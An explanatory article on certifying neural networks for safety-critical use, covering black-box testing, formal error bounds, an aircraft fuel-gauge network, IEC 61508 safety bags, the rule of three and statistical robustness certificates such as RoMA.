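# Black-box analysis of neural networks, the limits it sets on certification, and verification by error bounds

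## What does certifying a neural network involve, and in what sense is the network a black box?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, steer vehicles and estimate quantities that are awkward to measure directly. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, a regulator will want evidence of safety before the system goes into service. Certification is the process of producing and examining that evidence. Neural networks fit the established process badly because developers can test them on many inputs but not all, and a person who looks inside one finds only numbers. Black-box analysis judges a network solely by its outputs for chosen inputs. Error-bound verification proves mathematically that the output, or its distance from a correct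 answer, stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range.

### A fuel gauge as a fixed function

One small example is a network that estimates the mass of fuel left in an aircraft. Aircraft often carry fuel in their wings, where it shifts as the aircraft banks and climbs, so its mass is hard to measure in flight. Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained the network in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*. It takes twelve numbers, the readings of nine pressure sensors in the tank and the aircraft's acceleration along three axes, and outputs a single number, the fuel mass.

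In between stand three layers of units, with 64 units in the first, 32 in the next and 12 in the last. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a constant called a weight, sums the products and adds one more constant, a bias. It then applies an activation function, here the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero. If x is the list of numbers entering a layer, W the layer's weights and b its biases, the layer's output is

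max(0, Wx + b)

with a separate maximum for each unit. Results pass forward to the next layer and never back, which is why engineers call the network feedforward, and a final weighted sum gives the fuel mass. The whole gauge comes to 3,321 weights and biases, which is tiny by current standards. It needs about six millionths of a second per estimate, against 26 seconds for a statistical sampling method that Sidrane and colleagues tried as an alternative.

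Training is the search for those 3,321 numbers. The developers begin with a simulation of the tank that computes noisy sensor readings from a known fuel mass, roll, pitch and air pressure, so the right answer for each set of readings is known. A training program typically feeds the readings to the network, compares the outputs with the right answers, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average squared error, repeating these steps many times. The result can be hard to predict. Zakrzewski, in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent on checking such gauges, argues that neural networks have a reputation for erratic behaviour because people confuse the training process with the trained network. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the same twelve readings always give the same fuel mass.

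The confusion persists in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which says that a network trained on data violates the assumption, built into aviation's software rules, that the same input produces the same output. This is a mistake for a network like the fuel gauge, which is perfectly repeatable once finished. The same work quotes a better observation from an earlier report on design assurance for neural networks, that the link between requirements and implementation is statistical. This is true even of the fuel gauge, because it concerns how the weights were produced.

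A network's outputs are repeatable only under certain conditions. A network that keeps learning in service may give different outputs for the same input on different days. A network may also behave slightly differently on an aircraft's computer than on the machines used to train it, and developers have to control this discrepancy. Even a repeatable output can be wrong. For example, a gauge can return the same incorrect mass every time for a particular combination of bank angle and sensor noise.

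### What a certifier asks for

United States airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function "under all foreseeable operating conditions". *AFE 87* (2020), a report by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), describes how the industry shows that ordinary systems meet this requirement. Its contributors came from organizations including Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration.

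Certification starts with hazards, which Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, describe as situations that could endanger people, society or the environment. The obvious hazard for the fuel gauge is a reading that is too high, because the aircraft then has less range than the pilot expects. Engineers look for hazards early, estimate how severe and how likely the resulting accidents would be, and write safety requirements that the design must meet.

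Severity also sets the assurance level, a grade of required rigour. Aviation has five levels, from A, where the hazard is catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Industrial standards use safety integrity levels, which run in the opposite direction, from SIL 1, the mildest, to SIL 4, the strictest. A function such as fuel measurement gets a level first, and then each item of software and hardware that carries it out gets its own. An item's level can depend on the redundancy around it, so the same network might have to meet different requirements as an aircraft's only fuel gauge than as one of two independent gauges.

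An assurance level describes the rigour of development, not a measured failure rate. AVSI acknowledges that the safety assessment contains no reliability figure for software. The industry instead assumes that development at the right level of rigour will keep design errors from contributing to a hazard, so the assessment depends heavily on what that rigour consists of.

Certifying software consists largely of establishing traceability. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers link each requirement to the parts of the design and code that fulfil it, and link the code back to the requirements. They test the program against the requirements to support the claim that it does what it should. To support the further claim that it does nothing else, they use tracing and, at the stricter levels, structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests executed.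 For example, if the tests for a hand-written fuel-gauge program never reach a branch that applies only in a steep bank, then either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

All of this goes into a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim in a safety case for the fuel gauge would be that the gauge is safe enough as a source of fuel readings on a particular aircraft. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support it: that the engineers have found the hazards, that the error stays below some figure for all permitted angles of roll and pitch, and that the code on board computes the same function as the trained network. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) point out in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that how much of the evidence must concern the network depends on the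 network's job. If an independent safety function stands between the network and any accident, the case can rest mainly on that function and its independence.

Safety cases also offer a way around rules that assume hand-written code. American regulators have worked on a scheme called the Overarching Properties, under which an applicant argues that the specified behaviour is the desired one, that the implementation conforms to it, and that anything extra in the implementation is harmless. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the scheme to a machine-learning system at level A. When AVSI reviewed the approach, however, the industry had no accepted method for arguing how much confidence a safety case deserves.

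### Why the usual software evidence does not carry over

Nobody writes down how the fuel gauge should turn twelve readings into a mass. Examples supply that information instead. AVSI argues that they can't replace a specification, because a set of examples may be incomplete, may not represent the inputs the system will meet, and guarantees nothing about anything outside it. The fuel gauge's developers can at least state a requirement, such as an error below a certain percentage, because the simulation supplies the true mass. A network that detects pedestrians in camera images is a harder case, because no formula defines a pedestrian.

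Tracing weights to requirements works even less well. None of the 2,048 weights between the gauge's first and second layers corresponds to a requirement, and no reviewer could tell from reading one whether 0.31 is a better value than 0.29. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, count this among the main obstacles to approving machine learning in aircraft. AVSI notes in a different context that developers can often delete more than 90% of a network with little effect on its performance, which makes it hard to believe that each weight has an identifiable function.

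Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it no longer shows how thoroughly the network's behaviour has been tested. A network's different behaviours come from different numbers passing through the same code, rather than from different branches as in a hand-written program. That code is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and any input runs all of it, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Writing the ReLU as an explicit branch, with one path for positive sums and another for negative ones, hardly helps, because the same few lines serve all 108 units and one set of readings will usually send some units down each path. Yet that test has tried only one pattern of active and inactive units. The gauge has up to 2^108 such patterns, about 3 followed by 32 zeros, although many of them may be impossible to reach.

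Zakrzewski answered such worries by comparing neural networks to look-up tables, which aircraft software already uses. A look-up table stores the right output for a grid of inputs and interpolates between the entries. Like a network, it is a large set of stored numbers that defines a function, so Zakrzewski argued that if a table is certifiable, a trained network should be too. The patent notes one difference. An interpolated value never lies outside the values stored at the corners of its cell, so an engineer can read the limits of a table's output straight from the table, whereas finding tight limits for a network takes further work. The comparison is good, but it omits another difference. Each table entry is the output for a known input, so an engineer can check it against the tank, but a network's weights can't be checked one by one in this way because no single weight is the output for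 a particular input.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with the existing processes up to level C in selected applications, such as classifying runway signs. At higher levels, according to the paper, the standard methods are not enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the US government, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

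### Testing and proof

A test runs the gauge on one set of readings and compares the result with the right answer. This shows whether the gauge is correct for those readings, but applying the result to nearby readings requires assuming that the function does not change unexpectedly between them. There are also too many possible readings to test them all. If each of the twelve inputs could take just 100 values, there would be 10^24 combinations, and at six millionths of a second each, the gauge would need about 190 billion years to process them.

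A proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once. For example, a ReLU unit with one input, a weight of 3 and a bias of 1 computes a sum between −2 and 7 for any input between −1 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 7. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs without running the unit. Formal verification uses a computer to prove such statements about complete networks, though the calculation is far harder.

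Sidrane and colleagues compared random sampling with proof on the fuel gauge. They divided the fuel masses into bands, drew 63,000 random samples in each and recorded the largest error. They also computed a proved upper limit on the error for sensor noise within three standard deviations. The proved limit was much higher than the largest error in the samples. The proof might simply have been too cautious, since it replaces the curved functions in the simulation with straight-line approximations that err on the safe side. To check, they ran the worst points found by the proof procedure through the original simulation and the network. The errors were close to the proved limit, so the large errors were real and random sampling had missed them.

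The result follows a general pattern in which the true worst error lies between the largest error found in tests and the proved limit. Tests are still needed alongside a proof because the proof concerns a mathematical description of the gauge, while a test can run on the actual computer that will fly. Kurd and Kelly want arguments from both analysis and tests wherever the stakes are high.

### Three meanings of "black box"

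People call neural networks black boxes for at least three reasons, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Sometimes the assessor does not have the weights. A supplier could sell the fuel gauge as a sealed unit and keep its 3,321 constants as a trade secret. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is concerned with this situation. It objects to a leading family of formal verification methods because they need complete access to a network's architecture and weights, which outside assessors of commercial models do not get.

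In other cases the assessor has the weights but does not use them. Winther and Fredriksen call an approach black-box if it makes no assumptions about the inner workings of the system, and white-box or grey-box if it relies on at least some access to them. Feeding readings to the gauge and checking the masses it outputs is therefore a black-box approach even when the assessor has the weights. The term describes the assessor's method, regardless of how secret or complicated the network is.

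A network can also be a black box when its weights are available and the analysis uses them, but nobody can say what they represent. Kurd and Kelly make this complaint when they say that ordinary networks scatter their behaviour across their weights in an "incomprehensible fashion". They hope for a white-box view that would connect each part of a network to a meaningful description of what it does. Zakrzewski also calls a fuel-mass estimator a "black box", although the patent's method of checking it needs access to the weights, because it combines a grid of tests with a calculation from them.

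The differences matter because one can prove facts about a network without understanding it. Sidrane and colleagues used every weight in the fuel gauge to prove a limit on its error, without needing to know what any of the weights meant. So it does not follow, as is commonly argued, that testing is the only option when nobody understands the network. It is clearer to call work that relies on outputs alone black-box analysis, and work that uses the weights and structure white-box analysis, whether or not anyone understands them. A supplier who hands over the file then makes white-box analysis possible the same day, though disclosure does not explain what the 3,321 numbers in it mean.

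## Why were networks that could only be tested kept to advisory roles?

In an advisory role, a person or another system makes the final decision and can reject the network's output. The fuel gauge would be advisory if the crew compared its reading with that of a conventional gauge. If they relied on it alone to judge how far they could fly, it would have a highly dependable role, meaning that an unsafe output could itself lead to a hazard. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly reported that safety-critical systems typically used neural networks only as advisers, if at all. They attributed this to the lack of any convincing argument that a network was safe enough to do more.

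### From opacity to advice

Kurd and Kelly start from the premise that highly critical applications need both analysis and tests. Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 recognised the same two kinds of argument for safety-critical software. In an analytical argument, a reviewer works out from the code what the software will do. For example, the reviewer can read the line of a hand-written fuel program that corrects for bank angle and calculate its effect at every angle.

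In their view, an ordinary trained network can only be tested. Developers can measure its overall error on examples held back from training, but they can't see from the weights what function it has learned or explain why it gave a particular output. The overall error is also a poor guide to safety, since a gauge accurate to 1% on average might still read 20% too high in one rare combination of bank and acceleration.

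Kurd and Kelly infer that engineers will struggle to identify and control the hazards in such a network. With ordinary software, engineers can use SHAZOP, a method in which they go through a design and ask what would happen if, say, a value came out too high or too late. They use the answers to find causes and remedies. This works best when each part of the design has a job that someone can describe, but a single weight in a network has no such job.

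The advisory role avoids the problem by putting something else between the network's output and an accident. It doesn't imply that the network is inaccurate, and Kurd and Kelly describe the existing applications as improving performance without enough assurance of safety. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, report that engineers still considered it impossible to prove such systems acceptably safe for uses like autonomous vehicles, partly because it is difficult to show how a network reaches its conclusions.

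### Five goals for a safety case

Kurd and Kelly also set out five goals that a convincing argument would have to establish. G1 is the conclusion, that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical setting. The other four are claims that would support it.

G2 requires the network to have "correctly mapped" inputs to outputs, which means it must compute the desired function, or at least a part of it whose hazards the engineers have dealt with. The fuel gauge might meet G2 only for gentle banks, and the crew would then use it only in those. To find out what function a network computes, an analyst can examine the individual units and weights, or change the inputs and watch the outputs, as in sensitivity analysis. Kurd and Kelly say that watching the outputs keeps a black-box perspective and will not be enough for G2. Kurd later developed a rule-based network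 to provide the white-box view they wanted.

A later restatement of the criteria replaced "correctly" with "safely", which makes G2 much less demanding. A fuel gauge that always reads 5% low is incorrect, but it won't lead a crew to overestimate their range.

G3 requires the network's behaviour to be predictable and repeatable, but a network that keeps learning in service may lose a response that used to be right. Developers can prevent this by fixing the weights before deployment, though Kurd and Kelly point out that such constraints give up some of the adaptability that made the network attractive. Fixing the weights also doesn't make the output predictable for readings that nobody has tried.

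G4 concerns faulty inputs, which Kurd and Kelly define as inputs outside the specified set. If a pressure sensor fails and reports zero, the system must either detect the bad reading and suppress it or still produce a safe output. They suggest a gate that passes only inputs from a validated region. They treat the goal as optional because some applications can rule out faulty inputs by other means. An engineer can build such a gate without knowing the network's weights, but it provides no assurance about what the network does with the inputs it receives.

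G5 requires that the network never produce a hazardous output, whatever the input. Black-box evidence can help most with this goal, because Kurd and Kelly suggest output monitors or bounds as possible solutions, and both can work on the output alone. How much they achieve depends on what counts as hazardous. Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one outside "a specified set or target function", and it is much easier to check an output against a set than against the target function. Two lines of ordinary code after the network can ensure that the gauge never shows less than zero or more than the tank holds. But a reading of 3,000 kg when the tank contains 2,000 kg passes that check, and such an error could leave an aircraft short of fuel. To rule it out, engineers must compare the network with the target function, which G2 covers.

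A monitor or a fixed range can therefore satisfy G5 by itself only where a dangerous output can be recognised without knowing the right answer. One example is a command to move a control surface further than the structure can bear. Error bounds address the harder case, where recognising a dangerous output requires knowing the right answer.

### Process and product

Kurd and Kelly want the evidence for these goals to concern the product. A product argument is about the finished system, for example that the gauge never reads more than 2% too high. Safety cases for conventional software commonly use process arguments, which are about how the developers worked, for example that they followed suitable methods, reviewed each other's work and kept records.

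Paven's thesis, *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (1996), is an example of a process-based approach to networks. Paven wrote it with Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment and whose quality criteria mainly concerned process. Paven argues that a network looks like a black box only at first sight and that assessors can validate it. He derives guidelines from good practice in specification, data collection, design, training, testing and documentation, and tries them on two case studies, including a system for detecting sleep disorders.

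Guidelines like these could reveal, for instance, that a team had trained the fuel gauge without any examples of steep banks. But following every rule doesn't guarantee a safe gauge, because two careful teams with different data will get different weights and different worst errors. Kurd and Kelly accept that the two kinds of argument are connected, since a more formal development process may reduce implementation faults. They object when process has to make up for knowing little about the network's behaviour.

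### Why ensembles and error bars did not satisfy them

Developers already had ways of making networks more reliable, such as ensembles. An ensemble is a group of networks trained in different ways for the same task, and the system combines their outputs, perhaps by averaging them. Three fuel gauges with different structures and training sets should make somewhat different mistakes, so their average will often be closer to the truth than any one gauge. Kurd and Kelly accepted that ensembles performed better on test data. They objected that nobody could determine what function each member computed, so the improvement was only a better test result.

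Engineers use the same idea for ordinary software. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s general industrial standard for the safety of electronic control systems. Its catalogue of techniques describes diverse programming, in which developers implement one specification several times in different ways and the system compares the results (IEC, 2000). The IEC warns that this neither eliminates design faults nor prevents errors in interpreting the specification. The warning applies even more to networks, where examples take the place of the specification. Three gauges trained on the same faulty simulation may well all give the same wrong mass.

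Diverse programming also supplements reviews and analysis of each version, whereas an ensemble of opaque networks is supported only by tests. Kurd and Kelly were right that an ensemble can't support a safety case alone, but it may still contribute to one. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report from 2024, includes ensembles and diversity among its measures for controlling failures, along with supervision of the AI component.

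Error bars express uncertainty about an individual output. The gauge might show 8,000 kg, plus or minus 100 kg, where the 100 kg estimates how widely the true masses vary for similar readings. Kurd and Kelly cited work on error bars by Aston University and Lloyd's Register. The same partners were behind Paven's thesis, which includes procedures for testing error bars and estimating an overall failure rate. Kurd and Kelly thought error bars might help with uncertain outputs, but that the network remained a black box, with no satisfactory way to determine its overall behaviour.

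An error bound holds without exception within its stated range, whereas an error bar can miss the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve and the bar extends two standard deviations each way, about one true value in twenty will fall outside it even when every assumption holds. Error bars are also least reliable where training examples are scarce, which is where a warning would be most useful. Kurd and Kelly's verdict on error bars therefore doesn't apply to error bounds, although they would presumably have asked what a bound reveals about the function inside the network.

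### What industry did

The evidence about industrial practice is more limited than confident statements about advisory roles suggest. Kurd and Kelly cite Lisboa's extensive 2001 review of neural networks in safety-related applications, written for the UK Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. They name medicine, industrial process control and defence as typical areas, and say that the networks' roles had been advisory because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument. That explanation is plausible, but they don't compare it with other possible causes, such as cost or customers' caution.

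Paven's thesis describes a slightly different role for networks in the 1990s. In live control applications, a network more often supplied a conventional controller with a model of the machinery than acted as the controller itself. No person approved each output. Conventional software decided how to use it, and whether that software could reject a bad value depended on the design.

Some networks went beyond advisory roles. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes flights in the early 2000s in which NASA put an adaptive neural network in the control loop of a modified F-15 fighter. The aim was to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces, and to improve certain manoeuvres. The verification approach explored the possible states by Monte Carlo simulation, running the system on a large number of random cases. The evidence for a network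 that directly affected the controls therefore came from testing. But these were experimental flights over a sparsely populated desert with a pilot on board, and nobody proposed using them to justify carrying passengers.

The restriction to advisory roles no longer describes British industry well, if it ever did. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) aimed to document current uses for HSE. According to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, HSE's report covers about 250 cases of AI in development or in service. One of the four main areas is the control of equipment and process plant, including autonomous vehicles, robots and industrial processes. This category clearly extends beyond advice, but it is too broad to show how many of these systems can act without approval.

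### What IEC 61508 said

The wording of IEC 61508 only loosely supports some writers' claim that it restricts neural networks to SIL 1, the mildest level. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's guide, makes a version of this claim about AI in general. The relevant entry in the standard is "artificial intelligence fault correction". A late draft of the software part (IEC, 1997) makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. Developers may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they explain why during safety planning.

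The entry also covers much less than AI as a whole. It describes systems that help to forecast and correct faults, using rules that developers might derive from the specification and check against it. These sound more like the expert systems of the 1980s than trained neural networks, which the entry never mentions. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety standards, concludes that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on the subject.

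The rest of the standard was probably the larger obstacle. From SIL 2 upwards, the 1997 draft highly recommends static analysis, in which people or tools examine the code without running it. As Ladkin points out, the standard's techniques don't handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse.

IEC 61508 did contain one technique that suits an opaque component, the safety bag. This is an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification from the main system. Its sole purpose is to ensure that the main computer performs what IEC calls "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the main computer approaches a dangerous state, one of the two computers must return the system to a safe state. The 1997 draft recommends safety bags at SIL 2 to 4.

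For the fuel gauge, a safety bag could start from the mass loaded before take-off and subtract what the engines have burned. If the network showed more fuel than that, the safety bag would reject the reading and alert the crew. This check wouldn't require knowing the exact mass or looking inside the network. But it would miss a false reading during a leak, because its own figure would also be too high. A safety bag also needs a safe state to return to, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

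It makes more sense to have a simple conventional program monitor the neural network than to use a network as the monitor, or "safety bag". IEC requires the monitor's own hardware and software to meet the appropriate SIL, so using a network there would bring back the original problem. Some have read the standard as allowing a network to serve as a safety bag. Its entry on safety bags doesn't say so, but the entry's only reference is to a paper on using AI techniques to improve software safety, which may be how the idea arose.

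### Does the argument hold?

Kurd and Kelly were right to demand analysis as well as tests. The 1997 draft also attributes assurance to the combination of static and dynamic evidence, and the number of tests needed to show a very low failure rate soon becomes impractical. The argument that only tests are available because nobody understands the weights is weaker, since both Zakrzewski and Sidrane and colleagues calculated with weights that nobody had interpreted.

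The claim about hazards is also too broad. Engineers can tell that a fuel reading may be too high, and what would follow, without examining the network's internals. In a presentation for HSE that doesn't represent the agency's policy, Chambers (2025) proposes identifying AI hazards by adapting established methods, including fault trees and the hazard and operability studies from which SHAZOP derives. Finding the particular combinations of inputs that cause the bad reading remains difficult. This is a serious gap, but a proved limit on the error could fill part of it, since engineers would then know the worst case without knowing its cause.

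Ordinary software doesn't fully meet Kurd and Kelly's standard either. The 1997 draft highly recommends formal proof only at SIL 4, and even there developers can omit it if they give reasons and the assessor agrees. At lower levels, much of the analysis consists of people reading the code and tools checking how data moves through it. IEC also lets developers rely partly on a component's record in service, which is black-box evidence, though it can be the sole measure only in rare cases. Kurd and Kelly ask for assurance "comparable" to that of conventional software, which requires less than complete knowledge. A network does badly by that standard where the evidence comes from reading code, though a small one might do better than many ordinary programs where the evidence comes from proof.

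The most doubtful step is the last one, that an adviser is safe because someone else decides. On airliners, the collision avoidance system issues resolution advisories, which tell the pilot to climb or descend. The pilot has seconds to react and is trained to comply. If a neural network computed those advisories, a wrong one could cause a collision even though the pilot makes the final decision.

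People also monitor machines poorly. Ladkin notes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of this kind of supervision for decades, and describes at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver didn't react. Autopilot acts unless the driver intervenes, so it isn't strictly an advisory system, but an advisory system works in much the same way when people accept its output by habit.

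A monitor gives no protection if it is switched off. When an experimental Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, its software had repeatedly changed its classification of her in the five seconds before the collision. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted a separate automatic braking system that might have acted as a rough kind of safety bag. According to Ladkin, that system was disabled in favour of Uber's own, which braked only a fraction of a second before impact.

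No one can analyse the human who makes the final decision either. Pilots qualify through examinations, simulator sessions and hours in the air, so the evidence for their competence also comes from observed behaviour. The argument for letting them overrule the network is that they have other sources of information and may notice when a reading makes no sense. A crew can catch the network's mistake if it has a second fuel gauge and half an hour to spare, but if it has only the network's figure, it has no grounds for using its authority to reject that figure.

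## How much can testing alone establish?

If the crew has no second gauge, trust in the network has to rest on evidence gathered before the flight. An assessor who sees only inputs and outputs must rely on test results. Tests without a failure support a numerical claim about reliability, but further testing strengthens that claim far too slowly for the most critical uses.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in service, and a tester tries n inputs drawn at random from the same population. The chance that every test passes is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can therefore reject any p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

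(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for any n above 30. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it the Rule of Three.

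If none of the 63,000 samples that Sidrane and colleagues took in one band of fuel masses had shown an error above, say, 2%, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than one reading in 21,000 in that band has such an error. That would limit how often large errors occur but not how large they are, so their proof could still reveal larger errors than the samples did.

The formula requires each test to be an independent draw from the conditions of use. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an hour of them provides much less evidence than 36,000 independent tests. Tests in gentle flight provide little evidence about steep banks. The tester also has to recognise every failure, which means knowing the true fuel mass each time. If the developers retrain the network after a failure, they have a new network and the test count restarts from zero.

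### A billion hours

Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to support that figure. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA argued that testing ordinary programs cannot feasibly establish that they are "ultrareliable", meaning that they fail less than 10^-7 times per hour. In their example, a system is allowed a 10^-9 probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10^10 hours. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites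 Littlewood and Strigini (1993) as acknowledging the same limit. It adds that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Butler and Finelli considered ways around the problem, including the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the falling failure rate as developers find and fix faults. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to cause a failure.

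Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but how much depends on whether the versions fail independently. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, independently, then two of them will fail together only about three times in 10^12 runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing can't easily rule out such correlated failures when the required reliability is high. If two versions fail together once in 10^7 hours, a century of tests will probably show no joint failures, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. The same difficulty applies to an ensemble of fuel gauges.

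The argument has an exception for systems that run rarely but can be tested quickly. For a system that takes one input a day, with each test lasting a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 1.3 years. They thought the exception was of little use because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, and systems that take inputs less often usually need longer for each one.

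A small neural network comes closer to the exception than one might expect. If the fuel gauge gives one reading a second, a limit of one bad reading in 10^9 hours means one in 3.6 × 10^12 readings, so the rule of three requires about 10^13 tests. At six millionths of a second each, one processor would finish in about two years and a hundred processors in about a week. Simulating the tank to produce the readings would take longer, but the main obstacle would be the simulation's accuracy rather than computing time. If real sensors ice up once in a million hours and the simulation omits this, the gauge could miss its target by a factor of a thousand and still pass every test.

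### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers another route from examples to guarantees. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training examples, provided both come from the same population. In its simplest form, with probability at least 1 − α,

error rate on new examples ≤ error rate in training + √((ln N + ln(1/α)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. N matters because training selects a network for its fit to the examples, and with enough candidates some will fit by luck.

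For large networks, N is enormous. If a computer stores each of the fuel gauge's 3,321 constants in 32 bits, ln N is about 74,000, and shrinking the square root to one percentage point would take about 370 million examples. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) tests an image classifier with 797,788 constants, trained on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For that network the square root is about 13, or 1,300%, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

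An ordinary test does far better. A tester who tries the finished network on 10,000 images kept out of training has only one network to consider, so N is 1, and the true error rate is unlikely to exceed the measured one by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Theorists have derived tighter bounds, for example by accounting for how far a network can be compressed, and some give meaningful figures. But they still concern the average error on inputs like the training examples, which a tester can estimate more directly.

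### A certificate based on samples

Levy and Perl make the strongest case for black-box certification in *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026). They point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act require evidence of safety without stating an acceptable probability of failure. They propose that a public authority first set that probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then sample the system's behaviour within that range and receive a certificate only if a statistical upper limit on the failure rate fell below the authority's figure.

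The scheme has several advantages. The supplier keeps its weights secret, and an outside body can repeat the test and overturn the certificate if the result differs. An updated network can go through the same procedure. The method also works on networks far too large for formal solvers. The authority has to decide in public how much risk is acceptable, a decision that developers would otherwise make privately when they choose a threshold.

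The sampling uses RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), a method that Levy and Katz (2021) designed for classifiers, which give each possible category a confidence score and choose the highest. RoMA starts from one image that the network classifies correctly and makes perhaps 1,000 copies, each with a small random disturbance, like the effect of a scratched lens or a noisy connection. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong category. It counts a failure if this exceeds a threshold such as 60%, on the view that a well-designed system would warn its operator about less confident answers.

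RoMA then estimates how often a new disturbance would cross the threshold. If the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, their mean and standard deviation are enough to calculate this. In Levy and Katz's worked example, the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059, so the threshold of 0.6 lay about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, which gives the image a robustness score of about 96%.

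Most sets of scores don't follow a bell curve, so RoMA first applies the Anderson–Darling test, a check for normality that gives extra weight to the extremes. If the scores fail, RoMA uses the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x by

(x^λ − 1)/λ

or by ln x when λ is zero. Software chooses the λ that brings the scores closest to a bell curve. RoMA transforms the threshold in the same way and repeats the test, and if the scores fail again it gives no result. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of 10,000 images passed without the transformation. The full procedure succeeded on 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another.

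RoMA uses a bell curve to estimate lower failure rates than simple counting can establish. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 samples can claim only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. From the same samples, RoMA can estimate a failure rate of one in a million by extending the curve past the highest observed score.

A second method, gRoMA, extends the result from single images to a whole category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz took 100 images from each of ten categories, ran RoMA on those that the network classified correctly and averaged the scores. To limit the error in the average, they used Hoeffding's inequality:

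P(error in the average ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/R²)

Here n is the number of images and R is the width of a range that every score must lie in. Robustness scores lie between 0 and 1, so R is 1. With 100 images and a tolerance t of five percentage points, the right-hand side is 1.2, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

Levy and colleagues obtained much better figures by instead setting R from the data, as five standard deviations on either side of the mean. The calculated chance of exceeding the tolerance was then below 0.16% in every category. But Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no score can cross, and the spread of 100 observed scores doesn't provide them. A rare image on which the network is very fragile could have a score far outside the assumed range, and such images are the most important ones to find in a safety assessment.

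The figures would be modest even without this problem. Aeroplanes had the best average score, 99.91%, but with a tolerance of five percentage points, the true score could be as low as about 95%, or one failure in every twenty disturbances. The average also omits images that the network misclassified before anyone disturbed them, and the network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images.

### The braking example

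Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of 10^-9 failures per hour and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. For each condition, they multiply the probability of failure by how often the condition occurs, and the results must add up to no more than the limit. For instance, if the lens is scratched 1% of the time and the network then fails with probability 10^-8, scratches account for a tenth of the limit.

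This is a sensible way to divide a risk. However, the example has no trained network, images or measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a structured proof of concept and leave the trial on a real system to future work, so it shows how the paperwork would fit together, but not that any braking system could pass.

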